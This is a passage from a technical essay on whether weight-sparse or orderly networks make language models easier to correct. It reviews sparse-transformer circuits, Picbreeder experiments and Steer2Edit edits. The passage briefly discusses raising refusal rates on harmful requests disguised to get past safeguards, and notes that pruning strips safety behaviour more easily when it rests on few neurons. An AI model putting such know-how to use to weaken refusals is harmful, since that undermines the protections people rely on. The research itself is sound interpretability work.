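The language models in the earlier experiments were pruned only after training had spread each behaviour across the network. A network that is also sparse during training might be organised differently, as Clune and colleagues' evolved networks were when each connection carried a penalty. If its behaviours were stored in separate places, a developer could correct one without disturbing the others, as the rival argument predicts.

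### Training with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

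A weight at zero still receives a gradient, so it can become active again if a later step makes it large enough. The pattern of connections therefore develops along with the weights' values.

The sparse models also had far more neurons than an ordinary model with the same number of nonzero weights. Superposition comes from a shortage of dimensions, so extra neurons might reduce it even without extra weights. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) tested this on a small network that had to decide whether at least one of eight groups of four yes-or-no inputs was all "yes". With eight neurons, an ordinary network got 78.7% of new cases right. The researchers then split each neuron into several and divided its connections among them, which kept the number of weights the same. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random, and to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together.

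A network with few weights therefore doesn't necessarily have little room for features. Pruning a finished model removes connections but adds no neurons, so it doesn't create extra room for them.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues tested their models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. To find the circuit for a task, meaning the part of the network that performs it, they attached a switch to every node. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which the network's parts read and write information. Switching a node off freezes its activity at its average over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current input.

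They then trained the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

The sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one without forced zeros) with the same pretraining loss, when both reached the same loss on the tasks. Changing a small circuit would still achieve little if the network had other copies of it, so Gao and colleagues also switched off only the circuit and left the rest running. Performance on the tasks collapsed, which means the network had no adequate backup. This is encouraging for correction, because in ordinary models the original fact often survives an edit along other routes.

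The circuit for closing quoted text has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the current position. The copied signal makes the matching closing mark more likely.

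With a diagram this complete, a developer can see which weight to change. Reversing the sign of the weight that carries the second signal should make the model choose the wrong closing mark. The side effects are less clear. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the model uses only 9 of them to close quotation marks. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, so changing one of the components could affect those purposes too. For a harder task, counting nested brackets, the main components have 283 connections.

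Understanding a circuit can also reveal a fault to correct. The bracket counter averages a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because chips process solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A developer who compresses a model to save money would have no reason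 to choose this kind of sparsity.

### What a single weight does

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for single weights whose effects they could describe across all of a model's training text.

They deleted one weight at a time and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not.

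Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the increase to 0.0009, the rest of the text accounts for 10%. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the rest of the text accounted for at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half the text. The strictest test averaged the results over ten new stretches of text.

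By that test, 15.0% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable description, against 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The fairest comparison is between two story-writing models of the same design, with 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the test.

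A developer can use a description like this to predict where changing the weight will have side effects. But even in the sparse models, most weights have no such description, and a rule that covers nearly half of all text would still count as one. Deleting a weight is also different from changing it to produce a new answer.

### The same skull drawn by two networks

Training for sparsity is meant to make a network more orderly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce disordered internal representations, even when the network's output is perfect.

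The networks in this study are small enough to inspect completely. Each network produces one picture. Its inputs are a point's coordinates and distance from the centre, and its output is the colour at that point. Plotting a single neuron's activation at every point also produces a picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site produced mutated offspring of the networks that drew them. The visitors had no set target, but one lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to copy that skull, and the two pictures look identical.

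In the evolved network, neurons produce symmetrical pictures from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final picture.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink, while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. They selected the examples they printed, but also published the results for all the weights.

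"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" describes the internals of a network trained to produce an image of a skull as a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for each half of the skull. "Entangled" means that mechanisms for unrelated things affect each other. Both would make a network harder to correct, because a developer would have to find and fix every copy of a fractured concept, and each fix to an entangled one would change something else.

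Kumar and colleagues blame the direct pursuit of a single objective. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way improves the picture's accuracy fastest, and it can do that by drawing the two halves separately. On Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Having a target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe, Picbreeder's evolutionary method produced more bloated networks when its goal was to reproduce particular pictures.

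They also distinguish an orderly network from a compressed one. The most compact network that draws a skull might have no separate control for the mouth, because the mouth never moves in the picture. A network could therefore be very compact and still lack the separate controls that a later correction would need.

### Objections, and what scale might change

The test of single weights may be biased against gradient descent. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated networks, so a lineage tended to continue only if its pictures still looked like something after small random changes. The trained network was not selected this way. The experiment may therefore show that networks tolerate the changes they evolved under, rather than that pursuing one objective creates disorder.

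Another objection is that the trained network might store orderly features as combinations of neurons, which pictures of single neurons would not show. Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing many weights at once in random directions. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained network's did not.

The most serious doubt is whether any of this applies to large models. A network trained on one skull is unlikely to learn that skulls are symmetrical, but a network trained on millions might. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls as a future experiment. Their evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 can do both. It may have unified the mechanisms or just learned more cases, and we can't tell which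 from its answers alone.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) cite newer evidence on both sides. Researchers have found regular internal structures in language models for days of the week and colours. But GPT-5's score on following instructions fell by 18.3% after prompt changes that preserved the meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models represent common topics in an orderly way and rare ones in a disorderly way. If so, corrections on obscure topics would be the hardest to make cleanly, but nobody has tested this.

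Their main experiment shows that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. They added a second network to compress the first network's activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. During training, they penalized the first network for activity that was hard to reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetrical internals, although the result depended on the random starting weights. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the original study.

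They also tried the method on a small network with a language-model design, training it to do division in a number system with 97 elements. Such networks often memorize their training examples first and learn the general rule much later. The network typically took 98,000 steps to learn the rule with an ordinary penalty on large weights, and 8,000 when the best version of the new penalty was added.

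Faster learning of one rule doesn't show that the network would be easier to correct afterwards. A penalty that favours compressible activity might even make the network less flexible, since Whitefield and Summerfield found that networks lost flexibility as they compressed their representation of a task.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that wiring also matters. They kept a Picbreeder network's connections, randomized most of its weights, and trained it by gradient descent. The trained network's internals were partly symmetrical, so some order can arise without Picbreeder's open-ended search.

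They also pruned densely connected picture networks. Their method removes neurons that nearly duplicate others, retrains the network, and repeats both steps. In one case, this cut 5,477 weights to 343. To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an image-reading AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods, including the one Kolbeinsson and colleagues used on Llama-3 (Wanda), scored zero at the same number of weights. The new method always scored above zero, though sometimes only 0.05 out of 1. The number of layers at which it worked best differed from picture to picture.

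These results suggest that the choice of connections matters more than their number. However, a weight counts as a success in the score if changing it leaves the object recognizable, even if the weight does nothing. The score is therefore a better measure of tolerance to change than of whether someone could alter the mouth without altering the eyes.

### Changing a few components or all of them

None of these experiments shows that a network with smaller, more separate circuits can be corrected with fewer side effects. Gao and colleagues came close when they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two models' internal activity. They altered the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other closing mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. But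 they changed only the model's activity while it processed a prompt, not its weights, and they tested for the intended change without testing for side effects.

Jia and colleagues found that pruning image classifiers helped with unlearning, but those networks became sparse only after training, and nobody showed that their circuits were more separate.

Evidence on small and large edits comes from ordinary dense models. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models refuse more harmful requests, prefer true answers or reason more briefly. They averaged a model's internal activity over responses that showed the behaviour they wanted and over responses that did not, and took the difference as the direction of that behaviour. They then gave every attention head and every neuron a score, g, from −1 to 1, for how closely its average output pointed in this direction.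 The strength of the edit to each component was

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

Here ρ limits the amount of editing, and α controls how selective it is. If ρ is 0.2 and α is 0.8, a head with a score of 0.20 gets an edit of strength 1, while a head with a score of 0.10 gets none. If α is 0 instead, the first head still gets an edit of strength 1, but the second gets an edit of strength 0.5.

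Sun and colleagues compared their selective edits with edits to every component (α = 0). For refusals, the target score is the share of harmful requests the model refused when they were disguised to get past its safeguards. The score for other abilities is the average on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

| Model | Aim | Target score, selective | Target score, all edited | Other abilities, selective | Other abilities, all edited |
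|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | More refusals | 88% | 0% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | More refusals | 73% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | More true answers | 53% | 58% | 63% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | More true answers | 57% | 58% | 44% | 45% |

Editing every component destroyed three of the four models, while the selective edits preserved much of their ability. The selective edits still lowered scores on the other tasks. Before editing, Llama-2-7B refused 50% of the disguised requests and scored 36% on the other tasks. The extra refusals lowered that score by about eight points. Llama-3-8B's score fell by three points.

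The truthfulness scores are hard to interpret. After every component was edited, Llama-3-8B could not answer any question on the other tests, yet it scored higher on truthfulness than the selectively edited version. The truthfulness test only checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one, and a broken model can evidently do that more than half the time. The refusal results are better evidence because a broken model scores zero on that test.

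The comparison also changes both the number of edits and their total size. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and most have little to do with refusal. If ρ was the same in both versions, as the design of the comparison suggests, setting α to 0 adds a small edit to nearly all of them, so much of the damage may have come from a larger overall change. A fairer test would hold the total size of the edits constant, or adjust each version until both produced the same number of refusals.

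Editing fewer parts isn't always better either. Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit, the fact editor that avoids directions used by old knowledge, to change a single layer of Llama-2-7B. Refusals rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. The best edits for refusal and truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads, but shortening the models' reasoning required editing many neurons across many layers. Some behaviours may be spread too widely for a small correction to work.

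These were ordinary models, so the results don't show that training for sparsity would make correction safer. If anything, they show that some behaviours are concentrated enough to edit without such training. The models also weren't compressed, so the results don't show whether pruning would spoil such edits or make them easier.

A direct test would be to make the same correction in a sparse and a dense model with equal pretraining loss, adjust its strength until both had learned it equally well, and compare what else changed. This looks feasible for simple behaviours such as closing quotation marks, because Gao and colleagues have published their sparse models and the two story-writing models already share a design. For values, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside a dense one on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusal. If that produced a small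 circuit for refusal, refusal might also be easier to lose, since Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that pruning removed safety behaviour more easily when it depended on fewer neurons.
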